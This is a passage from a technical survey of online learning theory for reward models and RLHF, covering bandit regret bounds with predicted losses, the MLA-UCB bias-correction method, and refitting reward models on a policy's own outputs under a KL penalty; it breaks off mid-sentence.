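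An average reward model is unlikely to be this accurate. An error of 0.02 in each of the million rounds gives a sum of squared errors of E = 400. Errors of 0.9 on fluent false answers in about 740 of those rounds are then enough to bring E to its limit.

E also includes the noise in the feedback, because it compares predictions with the actual losses, not their averages. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to a certain kind of answer 90 percent of the time. Even the best possible prediction of the reward, 0.9, has a mean squared error of 0.09, so over a million rounds E is at least 90,000. To keep E below 1,000, users would have to give the same feedback to that kind of answer about 99.9 percent of the time. The guarantee is therefore useful mainly when the same output always receives the same reward, such as when the reward is whether code passes a fixed set of tests.

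The full bound also depends on the number of candidates, K, and the number of policies, N. It is of order √(dE) · T^(1/4) + d√E, where d = K ln N, compared with √(dT) for Exp4. With 100 candidates and 1,000 policies, the predictor improves on Exp4's bound over a million rounds only if E is below about 300, still ignoring constants.

### Why no algorithm can do better

The lower bound comes from the loss incurred in checking the predictions. Suppose T = 1,000,000, K = 4, and 500 different prompts each come up about 2,000 times. On every prompt, output 1 has a loss of 0.5 and the other three have a loss of 0.6. The predictor is exactly right, so E = 0. The policy set contains the rule "always output 1" and 1,500 other rules, one for each pair of a prompt and an alternative output. Each of these rules uses its alternative on its prompt and output 1 on every other prompt.

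Suppose one pair changes, so that an alternative on one prompt has a true loss of 0.4 while its predicted loss is still 0.6. The predictor is off by 0.2 in about 2,000 rounds, so E is 80. A learner that never tries this pair observes the same losses as before the change and incurs a regret of 0.1 in each of those rounds, or 200 in total. Trying every pair once to check for a change adds 150 to the regret when none has changed. Whatever the learner does, its regret is of order 100 either with the change or without it, whereas √E is about 9.

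Without prompts, there would be only three alternatives to check, for a regret of 0.3. The problem is hard because many pairs could each have a hidden error, even though trying a pair once would reveal it. In the general proof, the gap between the outputs is proportional to √E / (KT)^(1/4) and there are about √(KT) pairs, which gives regret of order √E · (KT)^(1/4).

This is a worst-case result, like the bandit lower bound. Its proof needs a policy set that grows in proportion to √T, and it assumes that a result on one prompt gives no information about the others. Wei and colleagues suspect that a smaller policy set might be enough.

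### When the learner doesn't know E

A learner can't measure E, because it sees the predictor's errors only on the outputs it chooses. As a result, no algorithm can get regret below order √T when the predictor is good and also keep it at order √T in every other case.

The proof extends the argument about pairs. If regret is far below √T when the predictor is perfect, the learner can only rarely have chosen outputs that looked bad. There must then be a group of prompts on which it probably never tried a particular alternative. If that alternative is actually better throughout the group, regret exceeds √T, although E is still below √T. According to the proof, cutting regret under a perfect predictor to 1/g of √T means that regret elsewhere can reach about g^(1/5) times √T. Ignoring constants, if regret under a perfect predictor is a thousandth of √T, regret elsewhere can reach about four times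 √T.

The algorithm that achieves √E · T^(1/3) drops the shortlist, because a bad predictor could make it exclude the good outputs forever. Instead, it chooses uniformly from all candidates in about one round in 10,000 when T is a million (again ignoring K and N). It also lowers its learning rate as the observed prediction errors grow. If the predictor is as wrong as possible, so that E = T, regret is of order T^(5/6). That is 100,000 over a million rounds, or 0.1 per round, a hundred times Exp4's 0.001. Regret per round still shrinks towards zero as T grows, which isn't guaranteed when running Hedge on frozen scores.

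Keeping the shortlist and choosing all settings without regard to E gives a bound of E · T^(1/4). For a million rounds, this improves on Exp4 only if E is below about 32, and for large E it guarantees nothing.

These algorithms also keep a weight for every policy, which is slow when there are many policies. If prompts, predictions and losses are independent draws from one fixed distribution, a faster method from Wei and colleagues matches the bounds in T and E. It usually follows the policy with the lowest estimated loss so far and occasionally tries a random output from the shortlist. Without a predictor, this strategy has regret of order T^(2/3), which is worse than Exp4's. When E is unknown, the learner chooses completely at random for the first T^(1/3) rounds (100 out of a million) and uses the errors it sees to make a deliberately low estimate of E.

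### Several predictors

Adding predictors also increases regret more with prompts than without them. Let J be the number of predictors and E* the total error of the best one. Without prompts, the added regret from not knowing which is best grows only with ln J. With prompts, regret is at least of order √E* · T^(1/4) + J for J up to √T. With a thousand predictors and a million rounds, a learner therefore can't improve on Exp4, even if one predictor is perfect.

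The proof uses J − 1 prompts, two outputs and J predictors. The first predictor gives output 1 a loss of 0.5 and output 2 a loss of 1 on every prompt. Each of the others makes the same predictions, except that it predicts a loss of 0 for output 2 on one prompt, which is different for each predictor. Any one of the J predictors may be exactly right. To find out which, the learner has to try output 2 on each of the J − 1 prompts, and if the first predictor is correct, each try incurs 0.5 more loss than output 1 would.

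For a learner that knows E*, the best algorithm for arbitrary losses has regret of order √(J · E*) · T^(1/4) when J is at least K. The algorithm drops a predictor once its observed errors exceed a budget of E*, and it uses the lowest prediction among the remaining predictors as the predicted loss of an output. With E* = 10 and a million rounds, the order is about 220 for five predictors, compared with 100 for one. A gap remains between this bound and the lower bound.

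### Beyond finite sets of outputs

All these results assume finitely many candidates and policies, and Wei and colleagues leave the infinite case open. A system that draws 16 answers from the base policy and picks one of them fits the theory with K = 16, but free generation does not. The noise term depends on the length of the shortlist, which can be much smaller than K. But among 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts, a great many slight variants of the best-looking answer will have nearly the same score, so the shortlist would still be very long.

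*Bandit Convex Optimization with Gradient Prediction Adaptivity* (Wang, Barik and Tan, 2026) studies problems without prompts, in which the learner chooses a continuous output, such as a vector of settings, and the loss is a convex function of that output. Before each round the learner receives a prediction of the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If it observes only one loss per round, its regret over T rounds can't fall below order √T, however good the predictions are. In the paper's hard case, the loss has a tiny constant slope plus a random offset in each round. The total error in the predicted gradients stays bounded as T grows, but the learner can't tell from single observations which way the slope runs.

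If the learner makes two observations at nearby points in the same round, the offset cancels. The learner then estimates only the difference between the true and predicted gradients, as in the corrected estimator. Regret falls to the order of the square root of the dimension times the total squared gradient error, and this still holds, up to logarithmic factors, when the learner doesn't know the error. This suggests that developers could collect rewards for two nearby outputs to the same prompt, although text has no obvious equivalent of a small step in a chosen direction.

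*Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback* (Luan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) studies a coding agent that works through a task in many turns. Before each turn, the learner sees a predicted reward for each of K ways to adjust the language model's internal activations, then picks one. It learns only the total reward, when the task ends.

To know which option earned that total, the learner uses shared random numbers that make it likely to keep the same option throughout a task. It corrects its predictions only after tasks where it kept one option, and weights the correction by the probability of doing so. The leading term of the regret is √(K·V), where V is the sum of the squared errors of all turns, each multiplied by the length of its task. There is a matching lower bound, and the leading term is the same when the learner doesn't know V. This agrees with the earlier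 results because the regret is measured against a single fixed option and there are no prompts.

In tests on real coding tasks, the method solved 65.0 percent of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, against 62.0 percent for the best fixed option. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, it solved 34.8 percent against 32.6, a difference of two tasks. But in simulations, the version that doesn't need to know V did about equally well with exact and random predictions, so its lead over a standard bandit algorithm can't have come from accurate predictions.

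*Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) describes a learner that decides which of K language models should answer a query. A predictor supplies rewards for some of the models the learner didn't pick. If it supplies h of them per round, pooling them with the true rewards reduces the factor K in the regret bound to K/(h + 1), but adds a term for the predictor's error. A second algorithm runs this learner alongside one that ignores the predictions, and its regret is of the same order as that of the better of the two.

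This result is consistent with Wei and colleagues' proof that a learner can't have both the gain and the safeguard, because the gain here is only in K and regret still grows as √T. Sridhar and colleagues also assume realizability, and that the predictor overrates or underrates each language model by the same amount on every query, plus noise. The learner can estimate that amount and subtract it. A predictor that fails only on certain prompts, as with the fluent false answer, violates the second assumption.

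A more practical safeguard is to give predictions less weight when the predictor has been inaccurate. In *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits* (2026), a language model predicts the rewards of the options that the learner didn't choose, and the learner adds these predictions to its data with a weight that falls when predictions for the chosen options are inaccurate. With a prompt written for the task, this cut regret by 19 percent on a news recommendation dataset. With a generic prompt, regret rose on both datasets the paper used, despite the weighting. This kind of check can only use errors on chosen options, so it can't detect errors on the others, which is also why E can't be measured.

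## Biased predictions that still help when the options are few

Wei and colleagues' corrected learner needs very accurate predictions. A predictor that is 0.3 too high on every output uses up the error budget E as fast as one that errs by 0.3 at random. Ji and colleagues show that with a handful of options, constant errors needn't matter. Their algorithm, MLA-UCB (Machine Learning-Assisted Upper Confidence Bound), can benefit from predictions that are far too high, and even from predictions that rank the options in the wrong order.

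### What the learner sees

The game has no prompts. In each round, the learner "pulls" one of K options, or arms, each of which has a fixed but unknown average reward. An arm might be a version of a website, a drug dose or a chatbot, and a round is one visitor, patient or question.

Before the first round, a model predicts rewards for a pool of n₀ cases for each arm, such as past visitors whose age and browsing history are known. The model may give every arm the same prediction if its developers trained it only on visitors to the old version of the website. Whenever the learner pulls an arm, it gets both the true reward and the model's prediction for the same visitor.

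The learner can use predictions like these to check whether an arm happened to get favorable visitors and correct for that, but not to tell which arm is better.

### Subtracting the luck of the draw

After n pulls of an arm, MLA-UCB estimates the arm's average reward as

estimate = mean true reward − λ · (mean prediction over the n pulls − mean prediction over the pool)

Suppose an arm's average true reward over 100 visitors is 0.62. The model's average prediction is 0.75 for those visitors and 0.70 for the pool, so the arm drew visitors who were easier to please than usual. With λ = 0.8, the estimate is 0.62 − 0.8 × (0.75 − 0.70) = 0.58.

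If the model's predictions are 0.3 too high for everyone, the two averages become 1.05 and 1.00, and the estimate is still 0.58. The error cancels because the subtraction takes place within an arm, so each arm can have a different constant error, and the learner doesn't need to know how large the errors are.

The coefficient λ is the slope from regressing true reward on predicted reward over the arm's pulls, multiplied by n₀/(n + n₀). This factor makes the correction smaller when the pool is small. If the model doubles all its predictions, the slope halves and the estimate stays the same.

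The method comes from statistics. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) used a large set of machine predictions to narrow confidence intervals, with no assumptions about the model that supplied them. Its estimator is equivalent to setting λ = 1. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) introduced a λ chosen from the data. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that survey statisticians had used both estimators for decades.

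The choice of λ matters when predictions are poor. The table shows the estimate's variance as a fraction of the plain average's variance, assuming a very large pool and predictions that vary as much as the rewards.

| Correlation of true and predicted reward | λ = 1 | Best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 140% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 36% |

The last column is 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation. At ρ = 0.8, the predictions account for 64 percent of the variance in true reward. The pool gives the average of that part, so only the other 36 percent adds noise, and 36 pulls with predictions are as precise as 100 without them. The variance is higher with a smaller pool. After 100 pulls, as a share of the variance without predictions, it is 42 percent for a pool of 1,000 and 68 percent for a pool of 100.

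These figures assume that the learner knows the best λ, but in practice it estimates λ from the same few pulls, which adds noise. For Gaussian (bell-shaped) data and an unlimited pool, Mani and colleagues show that the tuned estimate beats the plain average only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2). That threshold is 0.71 after 4 pulls, 0.35 after 10 and 0.10 after 102. The learner is therefore least able to judge the predictions when true rewards are scarce, which is when predictions would be most valuable.

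### How much regret falls

An upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm gives each arm an index, its estimated average reward plus a margin for uncertainty, and pulls the arm with the highest index. The learner may therefore pull an arm because it looks good or because little is known about it. MLA-UCB first pulls each arm four times, then follows this rule with the corrected estimate and a narrower margin. The margin has one part for the noise that the predictions don't explain and another for the uncertainty about the average prediction.

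The theorem assumes that each arm's true and predicted rewards are jointly Gaussian, so that they follow bell curves and a straight line relates them. The learner needn't know the means, variances or correlations. If the pool grows at least in proportion to (ln T)^(4/3), then

Regret ≤ Σ 2Δ ln T / ln(1 + Δ²/(σ²(1 − ρ²))) + a term of order (ln T)^(5/6)

The sum runs over the worse arms, Δ is an arm's gap to the best one, and σ² is the variance of its true reward. Setting ρ = 0 gives the best possible leading term without predictions. With Δ = 0.5, σ = 1 and 10,000 rounds, the leading term corresponds to about 83 pulls of a worse arm without predictions and 35 with a correlation of ρ = 0.8. The second number is 42 percent of the first, and this ratio approaches 36 percent as the gap shrinks.

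Ji and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can have a smaller leading term if its regret grows more slowly than any power of T on every problem of this kind. Even excellent predictions therefore reduce only the constant in front of ln T, and every worse arm still adds to the regret.

The second term makes the theorem less informative for realistic numbers of rounds. At a thousand rounds, (ln T)^(5/6) is 5.0 while ln T is 6.9, and the theorem doesn't specify the constant in front of the smaller term. It proves a gain in the long run, but only experiments can show how much of that gain appears in early rounds.

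Real rewards are rarely Gaussian, so a second version applies each choice to a batch of b people and uses the batch averages, which are approximately Gaussian. It requires that rewards have no heavy tails and that the gap between arms isn't large compared with the noise in a batch average. The leading term per arm is then 2(1 − ρ²)σ² ln T / (bΔ), so this version keeps the full variance reduction. However, the proof requires b to be at least 8(ln T)⁴, or about 18,000 people per batch for a thousand rounds.

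### Simulations and two applied studies

The simulations suggest that the method works well outside these conditions. The first simulation used five arms and 1,000 rounds of Gaussian rewards, with results averaged over 100 runs. The best arm had the lowest average prediction, so choosing by the predictions alone would have meant picking the worst arm. MLA-UCB still had lower regret than standard UCB whenever ρ² was above 0.1 and the pool held at least 500 predictions per arm. Regret fell roughly linearly as ρ² rose, and a pool of about 1,000 was enough for nearly the full gain.

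In a second set of simulations, the rewards were a sine function of two features plus noise, and Ji and colleagues trained four kinds of model to predict them. Without noise, ρ² was 0.85 for a decision tree, 0.68 for a neural network and 0.002 for linear regression, which can't represent the curve. With strong noise, the tree's ρ² fell to 0.16 and the network's to 0.28. MLA-UCB reduced regret more when the predictions were better, and with the useless linear predictions it did about as well as standard UCB. Standard UCB used wider margins than it needed, but since the two performed about equally in the linear case, those margins alone evidently gave MLA-UCB no great advantage. In the batched simulations, batches of 100 were enough for a clear gain, far fewer than the proof requires.

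In one applied study, the arms were three language models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In each round the chosen model answered a random batch of questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of over 12,000 exam and textbook questions in 14 fields, and the reward was the share it got right. The prediction was the share that Llama 3.1 70B, a model anyone can run without paying per query, got right on the same batch. This prediction was the same for all three arms, so it could not show which was best, but it did indicate how hard each batch was. The average ρ² was 0.146, and regret over 1,000 runs fell in proportion, by roughly 15 percent.

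The other study tested video recommendation with KuaiRec, a dataset from the Chinese app Kuaishou that records how nearly all of 1,411 users responded to each of 3,327 videos. The record is complete enough that the experimenters could look up the reward of any choice. They took 20 videos as arms and trained a tree-based model on the others, using 30 user features and 56 video features. The reward was viewing time divided by the video's length. The average ρ² was only 0.073, and regret fell by roughly 7 percent.

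With correlations this weak, the predictions help only after many pulls. By the Gaussian threshold, they help from the ninth pull of an arm when ρ² is 0.146 and from the sixteenth when it is 0.073. At the weaker correlation, it takes 320 rounds with 20 videos before every estimate is better than a plain average.

### Biases that don't cancel

The correction assumes that the pool and the pulls come from the same distribution. Suppose the pool dates from the holiday season, and the average prediction for its visitors is 0.05 higher than for visitors during the test. With λ = 0.8, the estimate is then 0.04 too high, and further pulls don't reduce the error. If every arm has the same predictions and the same λ, all the estimates rise by the same amount and the ranking doesn't change. But an arm with λ = 0.2 gains only 0.01, so it falls 0.03 behind an equally good arm with λ = 0.8. Ji and colleagues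 concede that the assumption becomes less plausible as the pool grows, since a larger pool has to include older data.

The prediction model must also not be trained on the rewards that are combined with its predictions in the estimate. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) calls this mistake double-dipping and shows with housing-price data that it makes confidence intervals too narrow. In the extreme case, a model memorizes the true reward of every pull. Its predictions for those pulls then equal the rewards, λ is close to 1 for a large pool, and the estimate reduces to the average prediction over the pool. The estimate then has the full bias of the predictions, while its margin shrinks because the model appears to make no errors.

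Seeing both rewards for the same case is essential too. Cheung and Lyu (2024), in *Leveraging (Biased) Information*, study a learner that has old rewards for each arm, possibly biased, but no matching old-style reward when it pulls an arm. They prove that, unless such a learner knows a limit on the bias, it can't both improve on standard UCB when the old data are right and match it when they are wrong. To benefit from the old data, the learner must rarely pull the arms that look bad in them, which is the same obstacle that a learner that doesn't know E faces. The result doesn't apply to MLA-UCB because MLA-UCB uses the pool only to estimate the model's average prediction, never as evidence of an arm's reward.

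### Models and policies, but not texts

These results don't transfer to choosing among the texts a language model could write. MLA-UCB has to pull every arm at least four times, and in the earlier example a worse arm took about 35 pulls even at a correlation of 0.8. At that rate, 1,000 candidate texts would take about 35,000 rounds, and the next prompt would need a new set of candidates. MLA-UCB also learns λ and the correlation separately for each arm, so ratings of one text don't help it interpret the score of another.

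The method also doesn't help when each arm is a single text. A reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so the average prediction over the pulls equals the average over the pool, and the correction is always zero. The method needs arms whose predictions vary from case to case along with their true rewards.

A chatbot, or any other policy that answers many prompts, is such an arm. To compare four chatbots, a developer could have each answer several thousand logged prompts and score the answers with a reward model. The developer would then collect human ratings on live traffic, sending more of it to the chatbots that look better. The logged prompts must resemble the live ones, and the chatbots must stay the same during the test.

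Human ratings are often the main expense in such comparisons. In *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward* (Lee and Kosorok, 2026), the learner sees the prediction for its chosen output before deciding whether to buy the true reward. The algorithm takes prompts into account and uses the rewards it buys to correct the predictions. With a budget of B true rewards, its regret is of order √(KT ln N) · (1 + √(T/B)), so buying one reward in a hundred makes the bound 11 times the bandit rate of √(KT ln N).

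A learner can do much better if it sees the prediction before deciding whether to buy a rating. Suppose two chatbots differ on only one question in 200, the prediction shows which questions those are but not which chatbot is better, and the learner can buy 100 ratings over a million rounds. If it must decide before seeing the prediction, it will probably spend much of its budget on questions where the chatbots do equally well, and its worst-case regret is at least 1,250. If it sees the prediction first, it buys a rating on the first question where they differ and learns which is better, with an average regret of about 0.5.

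Comparison by corrected averages also works for a chatbot that a developer has trained against the same reward model. Such a chatbot may produce many fluent but false answers that the model overrates. As long as those answers are equally common in the pool and in the live test, they inflate both average predictions by the same amount, so the estimate of the chatbot's true reward doesn't become too high. They do weaken the correlation between predicted and true rewards, so the raters have to judge more answers.

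## Refitting the reward model on the policy's own outputs

A frozen reward model keeps its errors, and training moves the policy towards the outputs it overrates. Developers can instead collect new comparisons of the outputs that the policy now produces, and refit the reward model to them. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Online Alignment Methods*, describes the common form of this loop. It starts from the base policy, and in each round it

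1. draws S outputs from the current policy for a new prompt and asks a rater to pick the best;
2. refits the reward model to all the choices collected so far;
3. makes the next policy by tilting the base policy with the new scores, which multiplies each output's probability by exp(r̂/β) before rescaling.

The fit assumes that a rater choosing among S outputs picks each one with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. When S = 2, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. Theorists call the loop greedy because it uses the latest scores without allowing for uncertainty.

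### Which errors the loop finds

Suppose the same prompt returns in every round, the base policy has 1,000 equally likely answers to it, and the reward model scores nearly all of them 0.5. The penalty weight β is 0.25, and raters compare two answers at a time. If the reward model scores a false answer 0.95, the tilt toward high reward makes that answer six times as likely, and it appears in about one pair in 83. Raters reject it, and the next fits lower its score. If the reward model scores a good answer 0.05, that answer appears in only one pair in 3,000. The loop therefore finds overrated answers, which do the most damage, much faster than underrated ones.

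A strong tilt removes this advantage. With β = 0.02, the policy gives the false answer so often that all but about one pair in three million consist of two copies of it, and comparing an answer with itself provides no information. Drawing the second output from the base policy would fix this case, because raters would compare the false answer with an ordinary one in nearly every round.

### Logarithmic regret under a KL penalty

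Most theory about this loop uses a different kind of regret, in which the penalty counts as part of the goal. A policy's value is

J(π) = average true reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

and KL-regularized regret adds up, over the rounds, how far J falls short of its maximum. The best policy by this standard is the base policy tilted by the true rewards.

Suppose two outputs have true rewards 0.6 and 0.4 and are equally likely under the base policy, and β = 0.25. The best policy picks the first output 69 percent of the time. If the reward model scores the outputs 0.7 and 0.4, the policy picks the first 77 percent of the time and J falls short by 0.0038. Halving the error cuts the shortfall to about a quarter, 0.0010. J is nearly flat around its maximum, so when errors in the scores are small, the shortfall grows roughly with the square of the error.

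This changes how regret grows. With t comparisons, the error in a fitted score typically shrinks like 1/√t. Over a million rounds, 1/√t adds up to about 2,000, while its square, 1/t, adds up to about 14. Over T rounds, the first sum grows like √T and the second like ln T.

KL-regularized regret is also a more lenient standard than regret in reward. In the example, even the best tilted policy picks the worse output 31 percent of the time and so loses 0.062 of reward per round. KL-regularized regret doesn't count this loss, even though the total grows in proportion to T.

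Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to explain why language models improve so much after only tens of thousands of training samples. They proved the first logarithmic bound for a learner that must explore as it goes. A 2024 analysis with the same lead author had needed a strong assumption that the data already covered the relevant outputs. The learner in the 2025 paper sees a noisy reward for its chosen output, not a comparison, and adds a bonus for uncertainty to every score, as a UCB algorithm does. Its regret is of order

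(1/β) · d · ln(|F|·T)

where |F| is again the size of the model class, which must contain the true reward, and d measures how often new outputs can surprise a model that fits all the earlier data.

Computing such a bonus is usually impractical for a large neural network. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, showed that a learner can do without the bonus and use comparisons instead of rewards. The loop draws one output from the current policy and one from the base policy. Regret still grows only with ln T, but for rewards between 0 and 1 the factor 1/β becomes exp(1/β), which is 55 instead of 4 at β = 0.25 and about 5 × 10²¹ instead of 50 at β = 0.02.

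Wu and colleagues also cover raters whose preferences no set of scores can match, such as when a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In this case, they fit the probability of each preference directly and treat the choice of policy as a game between two players. In simulations with six outputs and β = 1, the greedy loop's regret was slightly higher than that of methods with a bonus, but grew at a similar rate.

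The same paper gives a guarantee for a fixed set of comparisons, with no refitting. If the compared outputs came from the base policy, the comparisons cover its outputs in the right proportions. With 1,000 candidate reward functions and β = 1, about 119,000 comparisons are enough to bring the shortfall in J below 0.01 with 95 percent probability. With β = 0.2, the formula gives about 1.8 billion. This kind of guarantee can therefore hold without fresh data, provided that the tilt away from the base policy is limited and the model class contains the true reward function.

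### Counting only the top-ranked output

Kang keeps the loop but changes the definition of regret. After each refit, the learner picks the highest-scoring output among all those the base policy can produce. Its regret for the round, which Kang calls temperature-zero regret, is the true reward of the best output minus that of the one it picked. The outputs sampled in step 1 don't add to this regret, even though users may receive them.

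The theorem bounds total top-ranked regret by a fixed number, however long the loop runs. It also applies to online direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on pairs without a separate reward model, because this method is equivalent to the loop when optimization is exact.

Kang attributes the logarithmic regret in earlier results entirely to the tilted policy's random sampling. But a policy tilted by the true rewards also samples at random, and its KL-regularized regret is zero, so this explanation can't be right as it stands. The remaining regret comes from errors in the size of the gaps between scores. In the earlier example, scores of 0.7 and 0.4 rank the outputs correctly, so picking the top-ranked output has zero regret, but the policy still differs from the best tilted policy.

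The theorem needs four assumptions:

- The true reward belongs to the class of functions that the reward model can represent. The class must also be compact, which roughly means that a finite number of its members can approximate all the others to any given accuracy. All scores then lie between −B and B for some number B.
- Raters choose according to the assumed formula, so their average judgment is the true reward. If they share a mistake, the loop learns the mistake.
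- On practically every prompt, the best output beats the second-best by at least a fixed gap.
- The comparison covers only outputs that the base policy can produce.

The assumed gap in quality between the best and second-best outputs is hard to accept for text. A language model gives nearly every text some probability, so the second-best answer is probably the best one with a trivial change, such as a moved comma. Kang argues that developers can often treat imperceptible differences in quality as ties, but the theorem itself requires a unique best output.

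The gap condition also applies to every function in the model class, since any of them might be the true reward. If two reward models rank different outputs first, gradually changing the weights of one into those of the other must at some point produce a model in which two outputs tie for first place. A network whose weights can take any value in a range includes this tied model, so it violates the condition unless all its models already agree on the best output, which leaves nothing to learn. The theorem is therefore informative only for a finite list of candidate models or a class made up of separate clusters.

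### Why the total stays finite

The proof first shows that regret in a round is either zero or at least some fixed amount. Changing every score by less than half the gap between the top two can't change which output ranks first. A finite number of functions approximate the whole class, so there are only finitely many rules for choosing the top output, and any two different rules disagree on at least some fixed share of prompts.

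A reward model with the wrong top output must predict raters' choices worse than the true reward does. If it predicted them equally well on pairs from the base policy, it would have the same score differences and so the same top output. Kang's proof uses compactness to show that such a model's average loss per comparison exceeds the true reward's by at least some γ₀ > 0.

The raters don't see outputs from the base policy, however, but from the tilted one. Since every score lies between −B and B, the factor exp(r̂/β) lies between exp(−B/β) and exp(B/β), and so does its average under the base policy. Rescaling divides the factor by this average, and the result can't fall below exp(−2B/β). Every output therefore keeps at least this share of its base probability. With B = 1 and β = 1 the share is 0.135, so an output that the base policy produces once in 1,000 draws still appears at least once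 in about 7,400. A set of S outputs keeps at least the share exp(−2BS/β), and the guaranteed extra loss on the comparisons that the loop actually collects is

γ = γ₀ · exp(−2BS/β)

Finally, the average loss over many comparisons approaches its expected value. The probability that the fitted model still has a wrong top output after t rounds is at most 2G · e^(−ct), where G is the number of functions needed to approximate the class to within γ/32, and

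c = γ² / (128 · (ln S + 2B)²)

These probabilities shrink geometrically, so their sum over infinitely many rounds is finite. If L is the largest possible loss in a round, the result is

Total regret ≤ L · (1 + ⌈ln(2G)/c⌉ + 1/(eᶜ − 1))

### The size of the constant

For small c, the total is roughly proportional to 1/c, which contains 1/γ² and therefore the coverage factor exp(2B/β) raised to the power 2S. The table gives this part of the constant for pairs. The last column covers pairs in which one output comes from the base policy. The same argument applies there, except that only the other output loses probability.

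| B/β | Share of base probability that every output keeps | Factor, both outputs from the current policy | Factor, one output from the base policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 3,000 | 55 |
| 5 | 0.000045 | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10⁸ |
| 50 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 5 × 10¹⁷³ | 7 × 10⁸⁶ |

The last row corresponds to scores between −1 and 1 and β = 0.02, about the best value OpenAI found for its InstructGPT models. Showing raters more outputs weakens the guarantee. With four outputs and B/β = 1, the factor is 9 million.

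The other parts of the constant are also large. For pairs with B = 1, β = 1 and γ₀ = 0.1, 1/c is about 280 million rounds. Kang's proof shows that γ₀ is positive but gives no formula for it. If two models disagree only about an answer that the base policy gives once in 1,000 draws, at most 0.2 percent of base-policy pairs can distinguish them. Even if each of those pairs raises the loss by 1, γ₀ is only 0.002, and 1/γ₀² is 250,000.

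The exponential factor in the theorem at least partly reflects a real delay. Suppose three outputs A, B and C are equally likely under the base policy and have true rewards 2, 1 and 0. The model class contains the true rewards and one rival, which scores the outputs 0, 6 and 5. Both models have the same gap between B and C, so they fit comparisons of those two equally well. With probability 4/9, the first pair doesn't include A. If the fitting procedure then picks the rival, and β is 0.5, the next policy produces A about once in 185,000 draws. The learner ranks B first and loses 1 unit of true reward per round until A appears in a pair, which takes about 92,000 rounds on average. The theorem's factor for this case is about 3 × 10²⁵, so the actual delay is far shorter than the theorem allows.

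If the second output came from the base policy, A would appear in at least a third of the pairs. If both outputs did, the coverage factor would disappear from the constant, and top-ranked regret wouldn't count the poor outputs shown to raters. So in the proof, the policy's own outputs are a worse source of data than the base policy's. The proof shows that refitting on them doesn't ruin learning in the long run, but it doesn't account for how quickly raters see overrated answers. The guarantee is meaningful in practice only if the tilt is weak, which is one reason to choose the divergence budget based on the number of comparisons available.

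### A simulation with six outputs

Kang also simulated the loop, using lists of five numbers as prompts and outputs. There were six possible outputs. The reward model had 25 parameters and could represent the true reward exactly. Each run lasted 200 rounds, and Kang averaged 50 runs for each strength of tilt.

| 1/β | Total top-ranked regret | Standard error | Regret in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
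| 1 | 7.5 | 0.8 | 0.00012 |
| 2 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 0.00006 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 0.00030 |

Nearly all of the regret arose in the first 100 rounds, as one would expect if the total is bounded. Total regret didn't rise with the tilt and may have fallen, whereas the theorem's constant grows exponentially with it. The best output led the second-best by 1.9 on average, so B was at least 0.95. Even with the most favourable values of γ₀ and G, the theorem's formula would give a constant above 100,000 for this kind of sampling at 1/β = 1.

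However, the simulation doesn't test the theorem's loop. Like Wu and colleagues, Kang drew the second output from the base policy, here a uniform choice among the six outputs, so raters kept seeing all of them. The problem was also easy, because Kang's program generated random problems until it found one, the 47th, in which the best output led by at least 0.2 on all of 20,000 test prompts. In a second problem with a smallest lead of 0.02, regret still levelled off, though Kang notes that this can happen later when the gap is small. The fitted class violated the gap condition, since it included a model with all parameters at zero, which scores every output the same. Regret may therefore stay bounded in more cases than the theorem covers, but a test with six outputs and a correct model class is weak evidence about free text. Kang ran no experiments on language models and makes no claim about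 full-scale training.

### Which pairs to compare

In the example with three outputs, the learner compared B with C when it needed to compare one of them with A. Li and Yan (2025) show in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that adding optimism doesn't solve this problem. Their setting has a single prompt, a finite set of outputs and Bradley–Terry raters, and they measure KL-regularized regret.

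One of the algorithms they examine, VPO, draws both outputs from the current policy. It then looks for a reward model that fits the comparisons well and also predicts a large improvement over a fixed reference policy. In their example, one output has a true reward of 1 and two have 0, the base policy is uniform, and the reference policy mostly picks the best output. If the first pair doesn't include the best output, the comparisons give no information about its reward. The most optimistic model then gives it the lowest possible score and at least one of the others the highest, because this maximizes the predicted improvement. The new policy almost never produces the best output, so the next comparisons are again between the other two.

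Let R be the range of allowed scores. Li and Yan prove that if R/β is at least 3, then with probability at least 16 percent the policy's value J falls short by at least 0.5 in every round from the second up to round exp(R/β)/2. That final round is about 11,000 for R/β = 10 and about 240 million for R/β = 20. Changing the strength of the optimism doesn't help.

Two other algorithms, XPO and SELM, avoid this trap by in effect comparing an output of the current policy with one from the base policy. Li and Yan's second example shows where that choice fails. The base policy nearly always gives a terrible answer with reward 0. Two other answers have rewards R and R − 2, and the base policy gives each of them with probability 1/κ. Both beat the terrible answer practically every time, so the comparisons don't show which of the two is better, and the fitted model gives both the maximum score. With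 probability at least 1/64, the shortfall in J is at least 0.01 in every round from the second to round κ or exp(R)/2, whichever is smaller.

The actual shortfall can be much larger than 0.01. With R = 20, β = 1 and κ = 10,000, the policy splits evenly between the two good answers when it should choose the better one 88 percent of the time. Its value J is then 0.43 too low for up to 10,000 rounds. A greedy learner that draws its second output from the base policy would make the same mistake, because fitting only wins also pushes both scores to the maximum.

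In both examples, the learner is uncertain about a difference between two rewards, and its comparisons don't measure that difference. Li and Yan's own algorithm therefore replaces the fixed reference with a moving one. In each round it

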